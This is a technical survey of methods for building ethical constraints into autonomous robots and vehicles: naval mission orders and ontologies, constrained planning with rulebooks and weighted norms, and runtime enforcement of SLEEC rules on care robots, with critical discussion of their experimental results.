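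Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, also narrow the meaning of failure by reserving the failure branch for final, irrecoverable failures. For example, if an engine does not start at the first attempt, the goal is still under way. They allow loops as long as a time limit guarantees that the mission ends.

A remaining weakness is that all the constraints on a goal share the same branch. A vehicle that strays towards a shipping lane could move away and continue its search, but one with broken safety equipment should probably go home. The orders cannot specify different responses for these cases unless the planner splits the goal into smaller ones.

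This would matter even more for a care robot. If the door is open during an exercise session, the robot should close it and carry on, but if the patient falls, it should call for help. With only one violation branch, both events would lead to the same next goal. SLEEC rules can handle these cases differently more easily because each rule has its own trigger and response.

### One set of orders in several programming languages

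Planners write missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which uses XML, a standard text format that both people and software can read. AVCL has 12 types of goal, including Search, Rendezvous, Patrol, SampleEnvironment and Attack. A search goal might specify a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres, a range of depths and a required target detection probability of 0.8. The tactical level then plans the vehicle's route. AVCL also has lower-level commands that match the orders given on ships, such as setting a course or depth.

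Software can check that a mission follows the format before anyone runs it. Separate programs then translate the mission for different uses. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes translators that turn AVCL into Lisp and Prolog, and a simulator written in Java that reads AVCL directly. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* website provides a Python program for running missions.

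This is reasonable evidence that the orders do not depend on one programming language. The search-and-sample mission has also run in COMBATXXI, a combat simulator that the US Army and Marine Corps use. There is less evidence that the orders transfer between physical robots, because each robot needs its own tactical behaviours and sensors.

Translation is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of consistent clarity. The researchers say that it is not enough for an operator to understand a version of the mission that is later translated into vehicle commands. But a vehicle that runs the Lisp version of an AVCL mission is running a translation, and an error in the translator could change a branch after the commander approved the mission. A team could reduce this risk by running every sequence of replies through both versions and comparing the results, which would take a computer very little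 time for a mission with 57 runs.

### Matching a mission to a vehicle

Even a well-designed mission is dangerous on a vehicle that lacks the right sensors. To check for this, the researchers built the *Mission Execution Ontology*. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Software called a reasoner can draw conclusions from it. This one covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. Under its rules, for example, a mission starts with exactly one goal, and a constraint on a mission applies to all of its goals.

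Two relations connect the orders to a vehicle. *canExecute* means that the vehicle can complete a particular goal, and *canIdentify* means that it can recognise when it is about to break a particular constraint. The intended check is:

V can perform M if canExecute(V, G) for every goal G in M, and canIdentify(V, C) for every constraint C on M

A vehicle whose sonar reaches only 2,000 metres would fail this check for the search-and-sample mission, because it could not detect all ships within 5,000 metres. The operator would find out before launch. Townsend and colleagues describe a similar step, in which each proxy is matched to a robot's capabilities, but here software can do the matching.

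The check was difficult to write in OWL, the standard ontology language that the researchers chose, because they had trouble expressing "for every". They found it much easier to state the rule in reverse: if a vehicle can perform a mission, it can identify all of the mission's constraints. With this version, if a planner wrongly recorded that the vehicle with the short-range sonar could perform the mission, the reasoner would infer that the vehicle could detect ships at 5,000 metres and would not warn the planner.

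In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues reported two further problems with OWL. OWL has *open-world semantics*, meaning the reasoner treats missing information as unknown rather than false. If a planner forgets to give a mission any goals, the reasoner may assume that an unstated goal exists instead of reporting an error. OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If a planner enters both "search Area A" and "search Area B" as the starting goal, the reasoner may conclude that they are the same goal.

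Under open-world reasoning, a constraint that isn't stated may still exist. This suits the web, where no page contains all the facts, but a safety check must treat an unstated constraint as missing. The researchers were therefore exploring SHACL, a related language for checking whether data has a required structure.

### What the ontology leaves out

Brutzman and colleagues claim that the ontology can prove that no run of a mission breaks its constraints. This is true only of the model, in which a vehicle always recognises an imminent violation and moves to the next goal, and they acknowledge that the method assumes this ability. They also acknowledge that the ontology leaves out what each constraint means and which conditions signal a coming violation, so developers have to describe these separately.

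The relation canIdentify is therefore a yes-or-no statement that someone makes about a vehicle. Suppose the vehicle's sonar detects nine out of ten small boats at the required distance. If the planner enters yes, the ontology treats the vehicle like one that detects them all. When the sonar misses a boat, the vehicle won't report a violation, and the mission will continue on its success branch until the vehicle hits the boat.

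Because constraints are only labels, the ontology also cannot detect a conflict between a constraint and a goal. In the search-and-sample mission, the vehicle must keep 1,000 metres from surface vessels and must also meet vehicle 2. If the distance constraint applied to that goal and vehicle 2 were on the surface, the meeting would be impossible. The solver that Feng and colleagues used for SLEEC rules could find a comparable fault if someone described the meeting as one of the robot's purposes.

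The ontology also does not check that the right constraints are present. The Naval Postgraduate School website has queries that list a mission's goals and branches, find its first goal and detect goals that lead back to themselves. Queries to confirm that a mission includes the ethical constraints it needs are still described as future work. With the existing queries, a mission that included an Attack goal but no requirement for human permission could pass as long as its branches were in order. For now, only the person who approves the orders can catch that omission.

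That person also has to settle any conflict between values beforehand, since Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already resolved competing ethical priorities. They prefer this to planners that maximise a numerical reward, which they fear could put mission success above ethical behaviour. But the method therefore can't help decide questions such as whether a person's privacy outweighs their distress.

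### Four naval scenarios

In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four scenarios, in a project funded by the weapons manufacturer Raytheon. Each scenario corresponds to a level of qualification that a vehicle might earn, much as a sailor does:

| Level | Scenario | The vehicle's task | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Sailor overboard | Find the sailor and stay close until rescue | Avoiding other rescuers |
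| Intermediate | Lifeboat | Find and track a distant lifeboat | Long distance and unreliable communication |
| Advanced | Pirate attack | Warn off pirates who are chasing a merchant ship, and attack if ordered | Lethal force and a long mission |
| Operational standard | Hospital ship decoy | Respond to an apparent threat | Deliberate deception |

In the first scenario, a person on the ship can take manual control of the vehicle or order it to keep clear. The lifeboat may be over the horizon, so the orders have to specify what the vehicle does by default if it loses contact or runs low on fuel. In the pirate scenario, the vehicle can repeat some steps but must wait for a human decision at certain points. The commander must confirm the vehicle's identification of the pirates and order lethal force before the vehicle can use it.

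In both versions of the hospital ship scenario, an enemy arranges for a hospital ship to give off the electronic signals of a warship. In the first, a swarm of robots detects the signals and attacks immediately, which is a war crime. In the second, the robots compare the signals with other information about the ship and need human permission to attack. They do not get it, so they report the threat and start looking for whoever is responsible.

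Brutzman and colleagues present this as evidence that ethical control also makes a force more effective, since it avoids destroying a friendly or neutral ship. However, they wrote both sets of orders, and the first set has no identification step and no human approval. The comparison illustrates why those constraints matter, but a planner who had not thought of a decoy could still leave them out. The comparison also doesn't show how often the same signals would deceive a commander, who may well approve the attack after seeing only what the robots report.

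The scenario is meant to represent conditions in which an enemy may be jamming communications. If the vehicle cannot reach its commander for permission, it cannot attack even a real warship. Waiting is a sensible default for lethal force because a delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken attack. For a lifesaving task, such as helping the unconscious person in the ALMI kitchen, the default should often be to act when permission cannot be obtained.

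### Tests in simulation and at sea

In the 1990s the school's researchers built Phoenix, a robot submarine about six feet long that carried out missions in Monterey Bay. Its strategic level used Prolog to work out what to do from a set of rules and facts. All of its missions in the water succeeded, but the researchers could not test every possible run and worried that a contradiction in the rules would make the vehicle unpredictable, so they now prefer a fixed diagram of goals to general rules. This objection is weaker against rule sets like those in SLEEC, which software can check for contradictions.

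In the early 2000s, Phoenix's successor, Aries, carried out missions with success and failure branches in the open sea. According to Brutzman and colleagues, neither vehicle's mission software included ethical constraints. The sea trials are therefore evidence for the three-level architecture and branching missions, but not for the third branch or the ontology.

The constrained missions have run in simulation and in tests where a person supplies the replies. In their 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues still listed automatic testing of every run as future work. That December, according to the Naval Postgraduate School website, Jon Cefalu demonstrated a Python program that exhaustively tests variations of a mission and detects loops. Cefalu also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game based on the language model GPT-3, whose responses were "occasionally outlandish".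 Odd replies could be useful in a rehearsal because they may suggest events the planner has not considered.

A year later, Brutzman and Blais (2021), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, described the ontology's concepts as demonstrated in tests and simulation, with field experiments still to come. The latest dated event on the project's website is a workshop in March 2022, and there are no known results from 2025 or 2026. Until someone runs a constrained mission at sea, the main open question is how reliably a real vehicle can detect that it is about to break a constraint.

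## How can constraints be built into the robot's planning?

Mission orders work when a person can break a task into a few goals in advance. A delivery robot crossing a city meets too many situations for that, so it usually chooses its own actions by maximising a numerical reward. Brutzman and colleagues distrusted such planners because they might choose unethical actions to complete the mission. Whether they do depends on how engineers include the ethical constraints in the planner's calculation.

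### Planning as choosing a policy

Engineers usually describe the planning problem as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward for each step. A *policy*, π, assigns an action to every state, such as "at the bridge, cross if the battery is above 30 percent, otherwise turn back". The value of a policy, V(π), is the total reward the robot can expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less. Planning means finding the policy with the highest value.

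Because a policy covers the whole journey, the robot can avoid a street that is harmless in itself but leads only to places where it would have to break a rule. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) points out that an ethical governor like Arkin's cannot plan ahead in this way because it evaluates only the immediate action.

### A test that a policy passes or fails

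Svegliato and colleagues keep the task and the ethics in separate parts of the problem. The decision process describes only the task. A *moral principle*, ρ, is a test that a whole policy passes or fails, which is much narrower than a principle such as privacy. An *ethical context* supplies the information the test needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The planner then has to:

maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π) being true

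Reward therefore decides only between policies that pass. The *price of morality*, ψ, is the reward that the robot gives up:

ψ = the largest difference, over all starting states, between V(π*) and V(π*ρ)

Here π* is the best policy without the test, and π*ρ is the best policy that passes it. If no policy passes, the developers have to reconsider the system.

The researchers offer three tests, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

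- *Divine command theory*: no action may have any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- *Prima facie duties*: each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- *Virtue ethics*: the robot may only do what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

To find the best policy, the planner treats the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s as an unknown, μ(s, a). The first test then becomes an equation for every state, action and forbidden state f:

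T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0

If an action might lead to f, T is above zero, so the robot must never take that action. All three tests are linear in μ, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem.

Svegliato and colleagues simulated a self-driving car on three trips through a small city. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the unconstrained policy's value:

| Test | What it required | Price across the three trips |
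|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 15–20% |
| Forbidden states | Also slow down when there are many pedestrians | 21–28% |
| Duties | Low tolerance for neglect | 16–24% |
| Duties | High tolerance for neglect | 7–19% |
| Exemplar | Cautious speeds | 21–28% |
| Exemplar | Also avoid highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

The reward was based on travel time, so a 94 percent loss of reward means the trip took almost twice as long. On every trip, the stricter forbidden-states test and the cautious exemplar reduced the reward by the same amount, although they come from different ethical theories. This can happen because the loss depends on the behaviour a test allows, and two theories can allow the same behaviour.

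### The delivery robot and the school

The simplest alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot breaks a rule. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one for each minute it takes. The fast route takes 10 minutes but passes a school while children are outside, and people have decided the robot should keep away. The slow route normally takes 16 minutes. Without a constraint, the fast route scores 90 and the slow one 84, so the robot passes the school.

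A penalty of 8 lowers the fast route's score to 82. A hard constraint removes the fast route from the comparison. The robot can also stay at the depot, which scores 0.

| Slow route | Its score | Choice with a penalty of 8 | Choice with a hard constraint | Price of morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 84 | Slow route | Slow route | 6 |
| 30 minutes, because of roadworks | 70 | Fast route | Slow route | 20 |
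| Closed | None | Fast route | Stay at the depot | 90 |

The penalty and the hard constraint give different answers whenever the robot gains more by breaking the rule than it loses to the penalty. A penalty of 100 would give the same answers as the hard constraint in all three rows, because the robot can't gain that much from any delivery.

Uncertainty weakens even a large penalty. Suppose children are outside on only one trip in five, and the robot finds out too late to turn back. The penalty of 100 then averages 20 per trip, so the fast route scores 70 and the robot takes it whenever the slow route needs more than 30 minutes. The forbidden-states test still rules out the fast route because the robot might meet the children.

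A constraint on averages is less strict. If the robot may meet the children on at most 10 percent of trips, its best policy on a normal day is to choose between the routes by tossing a coin, which gives an average score of 87. The simulated car did something similar under the duties test, driving faster on the first road with some probability. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random policies from its method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision.

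Svegliato and colleagues object to putting ethics into the reward for two reasons. A small change to the reward can change behaviour greatly and unpredictably, and the designer has to convert unlike things into one unit, as when children's safety was converted into minutes with the penalty of 8.

In one study, seven planning and robotics experts each tried to program a car that would break certain speed rules at most once per trip on average, once by editing the reward and once by defining duties with a tolerance. All the policies built from duties met the requirement and were as fast as the requirement allowed. Most of the policies built by editing the reward either were too slow or broke the rules too often. Defining duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for editing the reward. However, the sample was small, and the task suited the duties method because a tolerance directly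 expresses "at most once on average".

### Ranking the rules

Two hard constraints can leave the robot with no policy that satisfies both. If the parcel contains insulin that must arrive within the hour, and the slow route is closed, the robot cannot both deliver it on time and avoid the school. SLEEC rules settle such conflicts in advance, with an "unless" clause for each foreseen situation. A planner can instead compare how badly each option breaks the rules.

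Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule, r, gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is 0 if the outcome fully complies. For a rule against hurting people, the score could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so the car brakes even when it cannot avoid a collision. The ranking compares two outcomes, x and y, as follows:

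x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

A plan that does worse than another on one rule is preferred only if it does better on a more important rule. For example, a car will cross a double line if that is the only way to avoid hitting an obstacle and the collision rule ranks higher. No outcome is ruled out entirely, so the car always has a least bad option. The robot carrying the insulin parcel passes the school if timely delivery ranks above the school rule, and waits if it ranks below.

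The order in which rules are ranked can change what the robot does. In one of nuTonomy's planning tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane, even though it would hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. A passenger could reasonably object to the second ranking because it puts avoiding fault ahead of reducing harm.

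A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. The ranking is a pre-order, which is like a partial order but also allows ties. If staying in lane and keeping clear of a parked car are unranked, squeezing past the car within the lane and crossing the line are incomparable, and the manufacturer may choose either. Censi and colleagues want public debate and national regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups of rules to fit people's preferences between sample trajectories. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

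A strict ranking has its own problem, because the smallest improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. A robot whose top rule concerns collision risk might take an hour's detour to make a one-in-a-million risk slightly smaller. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids this by giving each rule a risk measure, ρ, and an acceptable level, γ:

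excess risk = max(ρ(violation) − γ, 0)

All plans with a risk below γ tie on that rule, so the next rule decides. The risk measure can be the average violation, the worst case, or the average of the worst few percent of cases. The last measure reveals rare disasters that an overall average would hide. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), Wongpiromsarn adds an algorithm that finds a plan and calculates a limit on how far that plan could be from the best one. The algorithm works on a simulated highway merge, but the designer must know how quickly each risk can change as the plan changes.

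A real-time controller can turn a ranking of rules back into penalties. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort driving rules into four tiers and penalize breaking safety rules by far the most heavily. Their controller replans ten times a second, typically taking 28 milliseconds each time. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one, and even collision avoidance is enforced only through a penalty.

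*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) preserves the ranking while giving the planner a single number to minimise. The method rounds each violation to one of a fixed set of levels and combines the levels like the digits of a number, with the most important rule first. A plan that scores 199 beats one that scores 200 because it violates the top rule less, even though it does worse on the lower rules. The planner ignores only the differences lost in rounding.

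### Weighing the rules

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, write each norm as a temporal-logic formula and give it a weight. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them get injured | 40,000 |

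At each time step, the robot can either follow a norm or suspend it and incur a penalty equal to the norm's weight. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, counting each step's penalties 1 percent less than those of the step before.

Suppose there is broken glass on the floor, vacuuming it would damage the robot, and a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for one step has an expected cost of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it has a cost of 200. The robot therefore vacuums the glass, even though doing so damages the robot.

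In another version, the robot can warn the person, who has an 80 percent chance of still being on the phone when it arrives. If it then leaves the glass there permanently, the cost is:

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

The first part is the penalty for interrupting, and the second is the penalty for a room that stays dirty forever. The robot gives the warning and leaves the glass. If its designers had set the weight for damage at 100 instead of 200, it would have vacuumed.

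When rules are weighted, minor violations can add up to more than a serious one, which cannot happen when the serious rule ranks higher. For example, permanently suspending a norm with a weight of 401 would carry a larger penalty than one injury.

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, the robot can pursue a separate task reward only through actions that keep the violation cost as low as possible, so it cannot break a norm to earn more reward. But this robot's task, cleaning, is itself one of the weighted norms, so Svegliato and colleagues object that the method cannot guarantee ethical behaviour. The method also needs complete knowledge of the transition probabilities, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

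Sometimes whole moral theories conflict. Kolker and colleagues consider Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16 percent chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 percent chance that both live and a 25 percent chance that Carla dies. If a planner rules out both stealing and risking a death, it has no acceptable policy.

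One method evaluates each policy in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against the policy if it violates an ethical theory and another policy would have been less likely to violate that theory. The planner then chooses the policy with the lowest probability of such outcomes. Stakeholders can rank the theories beforehand.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Penalties are also hard to prove correct. To prove that the penalised delivery robot never passes the school, an engineer must show that the penalty exceeds the gain in every situation, including unforeseen roadworks. With a hard constraint, the size of the reward doesn't matter, so the proof only has to cover the constraint and the model of the world. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that learn from rewards, by looking for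 the best policy among those that satisfy a logical constraint.

The proof fails if the model is wrong. If the delivery robot's model assigns zero probability to meeting children near the school, the fast route passes the test. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their system is only as good as its model and its ethical context.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured the effect of such errors. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, and a rule prohibited the centre cell unless a sign turned green. They ran three versions of the same planner 400 times each:

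| What the planner did about predicted violations | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Subtracted a penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discarded the action | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The hard constraint worked better than this penalty, which offset 6.7 centimetres of progress towards the goal. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap. Under the hard constraint, the arm sometimes failed to reach the goal because it had accidentally entered the centre illegally, which could turn the sign red and freeze the arm.

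The planner with the hard constraint still broke the rule in about a third of its runs, mainly because it had to predict the cube's position from camera images, and its predictions were off by an average of 3.1 centimetres, nearly a quarter of a cell. Giving it the true positions raised compliance with the full set of laws from 64.7 to 93 percent. Without the true positions, a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 percent, and the arm also reached its goal more often. The prediction errors also caused false alarms. In 68 of the 129 cases where the rules required the arm to move the cube out of the centre, the cube was not there.

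Compliance also depended on what "in the centre cell" meant. Waldner and colleagues counted a violation if any part of the cube entered the cell. When they rescored the same runs using the cube's midpoint, the planner with the hard constraint obeyed the rule 94.8 percent of the time instead of 65.5. For the delivery robot, whoever writes the school rule would also have to decide whether it covers only the street outside the gate or every street where a child might run out.

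## How are the rules enforced while the robot runs, and can another robot reuse them?

Engineers can rework a robot's planner to build the constraints into it, or they can leave the planner alone and put the rules in a separate program that monitors the situation and intervenes when a rule applies. De Sanctis and colleagues built such a program for their rehabilitation robot and called the approach SLEEC@run.time.

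### From sensor data to an obligation

Suppose that a patient stops halfway through a set of exercises. The program responds in four steps:

1. The *monitor* reads the robot's sensors and turns the data into conditions that the rules use. From the camera's count of repetitions, it works out that the patient is not exercising and has done fewer repetitions than expected.
2. The *enforcer* passes these conditions to an executable model of the rules, which returns an obligation: encourage the patient.
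3. The *executor* translates the obligation into tasks for this robot, such as speaking a particular sentence.
4. The robot's own *behaviour manager* carries out these tasks ahead of anything it had already planned.

The rule model is an *abstract state machine*, a set of instructions of the form "if this condition holds, set these values". A rule with exceptions becomes a chain of if-else instructions that treats each "unless" as nested inside the previous one, so an exception counts only if every exception before it also applies. Whenever a condition changes, a program called ASMETA clears the old obligations and evaluates all the rules at once.

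The team can also check the model with ASMETA before deployment. For example, it can feed the model random conditions and check that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. The robot then runs the same model, which avoids one of the translations that mission orders go through.

The rules respond to conditions in the world. Unlike Arkin's governor, they do not inspect the robot's plans. For example, one rule protects a patient's data when a person requests the data, but it would not apply if the planner sent the data to another computer without a request.

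The robot may also have to delay fulfilling an obligation, because the behaviour manager can switch tasks only when the robot is in a *quiescent* state, meaning stable enough to switch safely. For instance, a robot carrying a tray of food may have to put it down before closing a door.

### What "ethics-respectful" means

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the situations a robot can be in into three regions:

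- *Ethics-respectful*: no rule applies.
- *Ethics-critical*: at least one rule applies, and the robot can put things right by fulfilling its obligations.
- *Ethics-disregarding*: the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This can happen because it has no rules, because the rules leave something out, or because it fails to carry out an obligation.

The enforcer is meant to move the robot from the critical region back to the respectful one. But it can detect only whether a rule applies, so it can recognise respectful behaviour only if the rules are complete, which De Sanctis and colleagues state as an assumption. For example, if no rule covers filming a patient who is getting changed, a robot that films the patient belongs in the disregarding region, but the enforcer finds no applicable rule and treats the situation as respectful.

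The critical region also includes situations in which nothing is wrong. For example, the robot enters it when a patient is ready to train, because a rule then requires the robot to greet them and start the session. The robot may also remain in the region after fulfilling an obligation. At mealtimes it must remind a patient who is not ready to eat, and if the patient is still not ready after the reminder, the rule still applies. "Ethics-respectful" therefore means only that no rule currently requires anything of the robot.

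### Nine rules and four experts

The rehabilitation robot has nine rules. Three cover the door at the start of a session, and one covers a patient who stops exercising. These are the other five:

| Situation | Normal response | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The patient complains of tiredness while exercising | Encourage them | Do nothing if they prefer to exercise in silence |
| Someone asks for the patient's training or medical data | Share the data | Refuse and explain why if the patient has not consented or the person is not authorised |
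| The patient asks for food outside mealtimes | Explain why they cannot eat now | If their glucose is low, give them an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| The patient is not ready at mealtime | Remind them to eat | If they are asleep, wake them gently within five minutes or alert the nurse; if they are in REM sleep, let them sleep and inform the nurse; if they are also at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, alert the nurse |
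| The patient is ready at mealtime | Serve the meal | If they want food outside their diet, explain the diet and serve the planned meal; if their training results allow it or they are very distressed, serve a different approved food |

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts one at a time about whether the rules were correct and complete, and revised the rules as they went. One expert proposed the rule about tiredness. Another suggested supporting the main door rule with two smaller ones, to give the patient more say.

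The experts disagreed about the data rule. De Sanctis and colleagues had linked its exception to the principle of autonomy because it depends on the patient's consent. One expert argued that asking for consent is a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought the exception did protect autonomy. The team sided with the first expert. The robot refuses to share the data in either case, but the reason could matter if someone later wants to change the rule, because patients can often waive a protection meant to protect their own autonomy but cannot release a hospital from all its legal duties.

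All four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, and the team recruited them by convenience. The panel had no nurse, dietitian or patient, and it may have missed a problem with the rule about tiredness. These patients have diabetes, and tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar. The robot uses glucose data in the rule about snacks but not in the one about tiredness, so it encourages a patient who may need to stop.

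### What 750 matching tests show

To test the enforcement program, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and listed the obligations that the rules should produce in each. A small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, stood in for the care robot. It sent these conditions over Wi-Fi to a workstation running the enforcement program and recorded the tasks it returned. The tasks matched the expected ones in all 750 cases.

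This is good evidence that the program follows the rules as the team formalised them. Each rule uses at most four conditions besides the time of day, so 750 random cases probably covered most of the combinations within each rule.

The tests cannot show that the rules are right, because the expected answers come from the rules themselves. For example, the main door rule has the robot ask a privacy-conscious patient for permission to keep the door open if the room is too warm. But the published rule ends with an exception that the robot does nothing if "permission was not asked". Read literally, this means the robot asks only if it has already asked, so it never asks. De Sanctis and colleagues presumably meant "if permission was already asked". A test that takes its expected answers from the rule would pass with either wording.

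The tests also left out perception. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the TurtleBot partly so that its sensors would not interfere with the made-up conditions. In Waldner and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, errors in predictions made from camera images caused many of the violations. A care robot that mistakes a resting patient for an exercising one would apply the wrong rule.

The program added little delay:

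| Part of the system | Mean | 99 percent of cases within | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASMETA, which evaluates the rules | 1.68 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms |
| Enforcer, including ASMETA | 43.6 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms |
| Whole program, until the robot receives an obligation | 76.1 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms |

Most changes in conditions produce no obligation, and De Sanctis and colleagues did not count these changes in the bottom row, so the enforcer's longest time is greater than the whole program's. A delay of 76 milliseconds hardly matters when the response is to speak or close a door. The robot's full reaction time would be longer because it also includes recognising the situation, reaching a quiescent state and acting.

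To measure how the delay grows, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules and ran 50 tests on each. They counted each normal response and each exception as a clause. Doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the time ASMETA took. A set about as large as the biggest in Feng and colleagues' study, which has 39 rules, took 15 milliseconds, and sets with around 300 clauses took up to about 300 milliseconds. At that rate, the largest sets, with 1,200 clauses, would take several seconds. Hand-written rule sets are unlikely to get that big, but a team that merged the rules for many jobs and settings might notice the delay.

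De Sanctis and colleagues also connected the program to ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and demonstrated the rule for a patient who stops exercising. ARI showed the next exercise on its screen, and in another situation asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. The prototype did not yet support timed obligations, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest before the next exercise and could not have enforced the five-minute limit for waking a patient at mealtime. The demonstration shows that the program can control a real humanoid, but the demonstration covered only one of the nine rules and was not a trial with patients.

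### What moves to another robot

The rules and the software that evaluates them are the easiest parts to reuse. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) applied the same process to the firefighting drone from Yaman and colleagues' example. The drone and the care robot share an if-else template for a rule with two exceptions, and only the terms filled into it differ. The drone's terms include "person nearby" and "go home", while the care robot's include "already encouraged" and "alert the nurse". The drone example was worked out only on paper, so it does not show how much work a real transfer would take.

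For another robot, engineers have to redo the connections from sensors to conditions and from obligations to actions. This can change what a rule does even if its text stays the same. The rehabilitation robot uses its camera to tell whether the patient is exercising. A robot without a camera could use the activity level from the patient's smartwatch, but it might then class slow stretches as resting and show the next exercise too soon. Tomic and colleagues separate a norm from its meaning on a particular machine, which helps engineers find these connections, but engineers still have to test each one.

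The rules may also need to change with the setting. If the rehabilitation robot moved to a patient's home, where there is no nurse, four of the nine rules would include a response it could not carry out. The team could replace "alert the nurse" with "call a relative", but a relative may be unable to judge whether a session should continue, and the patient may not want the relative informed. People would have to reconsider these rules before engineers connected them to the robot used there.

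In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), experts write the SLEEC rules, and a developer writes a default version of each task that the rules affect, plus another version for each exception. For the curtain rule, one version would open the curtains, another would refuse and explain why, and a third would open them with a warning. A manager program monitors the situation and selects the version that the robot runs when someone makes a request.

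The manager works with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework for robots, so teams with different ROS robots could share it. *Operationalising Normative Rules in Autonomous Robotic Systems through Context-Oriented Programming* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) puts the reusable part of its approach in two Python libraries, one that interprets the rules and one that connects them to ROS. Every new exception in this approach needs new code inside a task, whereas SLEEC@run.time lets a team add an exception by changing only the rule model, as long as the robot can already detect the condition and perform the response.

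The rehabilitation study used two robots. The TurtleBot received the obligations from all nine rules but only stood in for a care robot, while ARI carried out one rule. A stronger test of portability would run all nine rules on two robots with different sensors, put both in the same situations with real people, and count how often they responded differently.

### Reusable governors and shared definitions

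*Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) describes an ethical governor designed to be reusable. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a way of programming agents around what they believe, want and have committed to doing. The governor has three types of software agent: an evidential reasoner, an arbiter and an execution agent. Their general versions contain nothing specific to a particular task, and developers fill in the details for each application.

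The paper tries this out in two case studies, one using utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and the other using deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions. This suggests that the structure does not depend on one ethical theory. Winfield's scoring layer was harder to adapt to duties because it was built around predicted outcomes.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* separates Winfield's consequence engine from the rest of the robot's software. The reworked engine takes a list of possible actions and a priority order, such as humans before robots. Given that order, it keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then chooses from those the ones best for robots. According to the paper, the engine can work in any environment that supplies a suitable model of each action's outcome. But that model is usually the hardest part to build for a new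 robot, and if its predictions are wrong, the engine can choose the wrong action.

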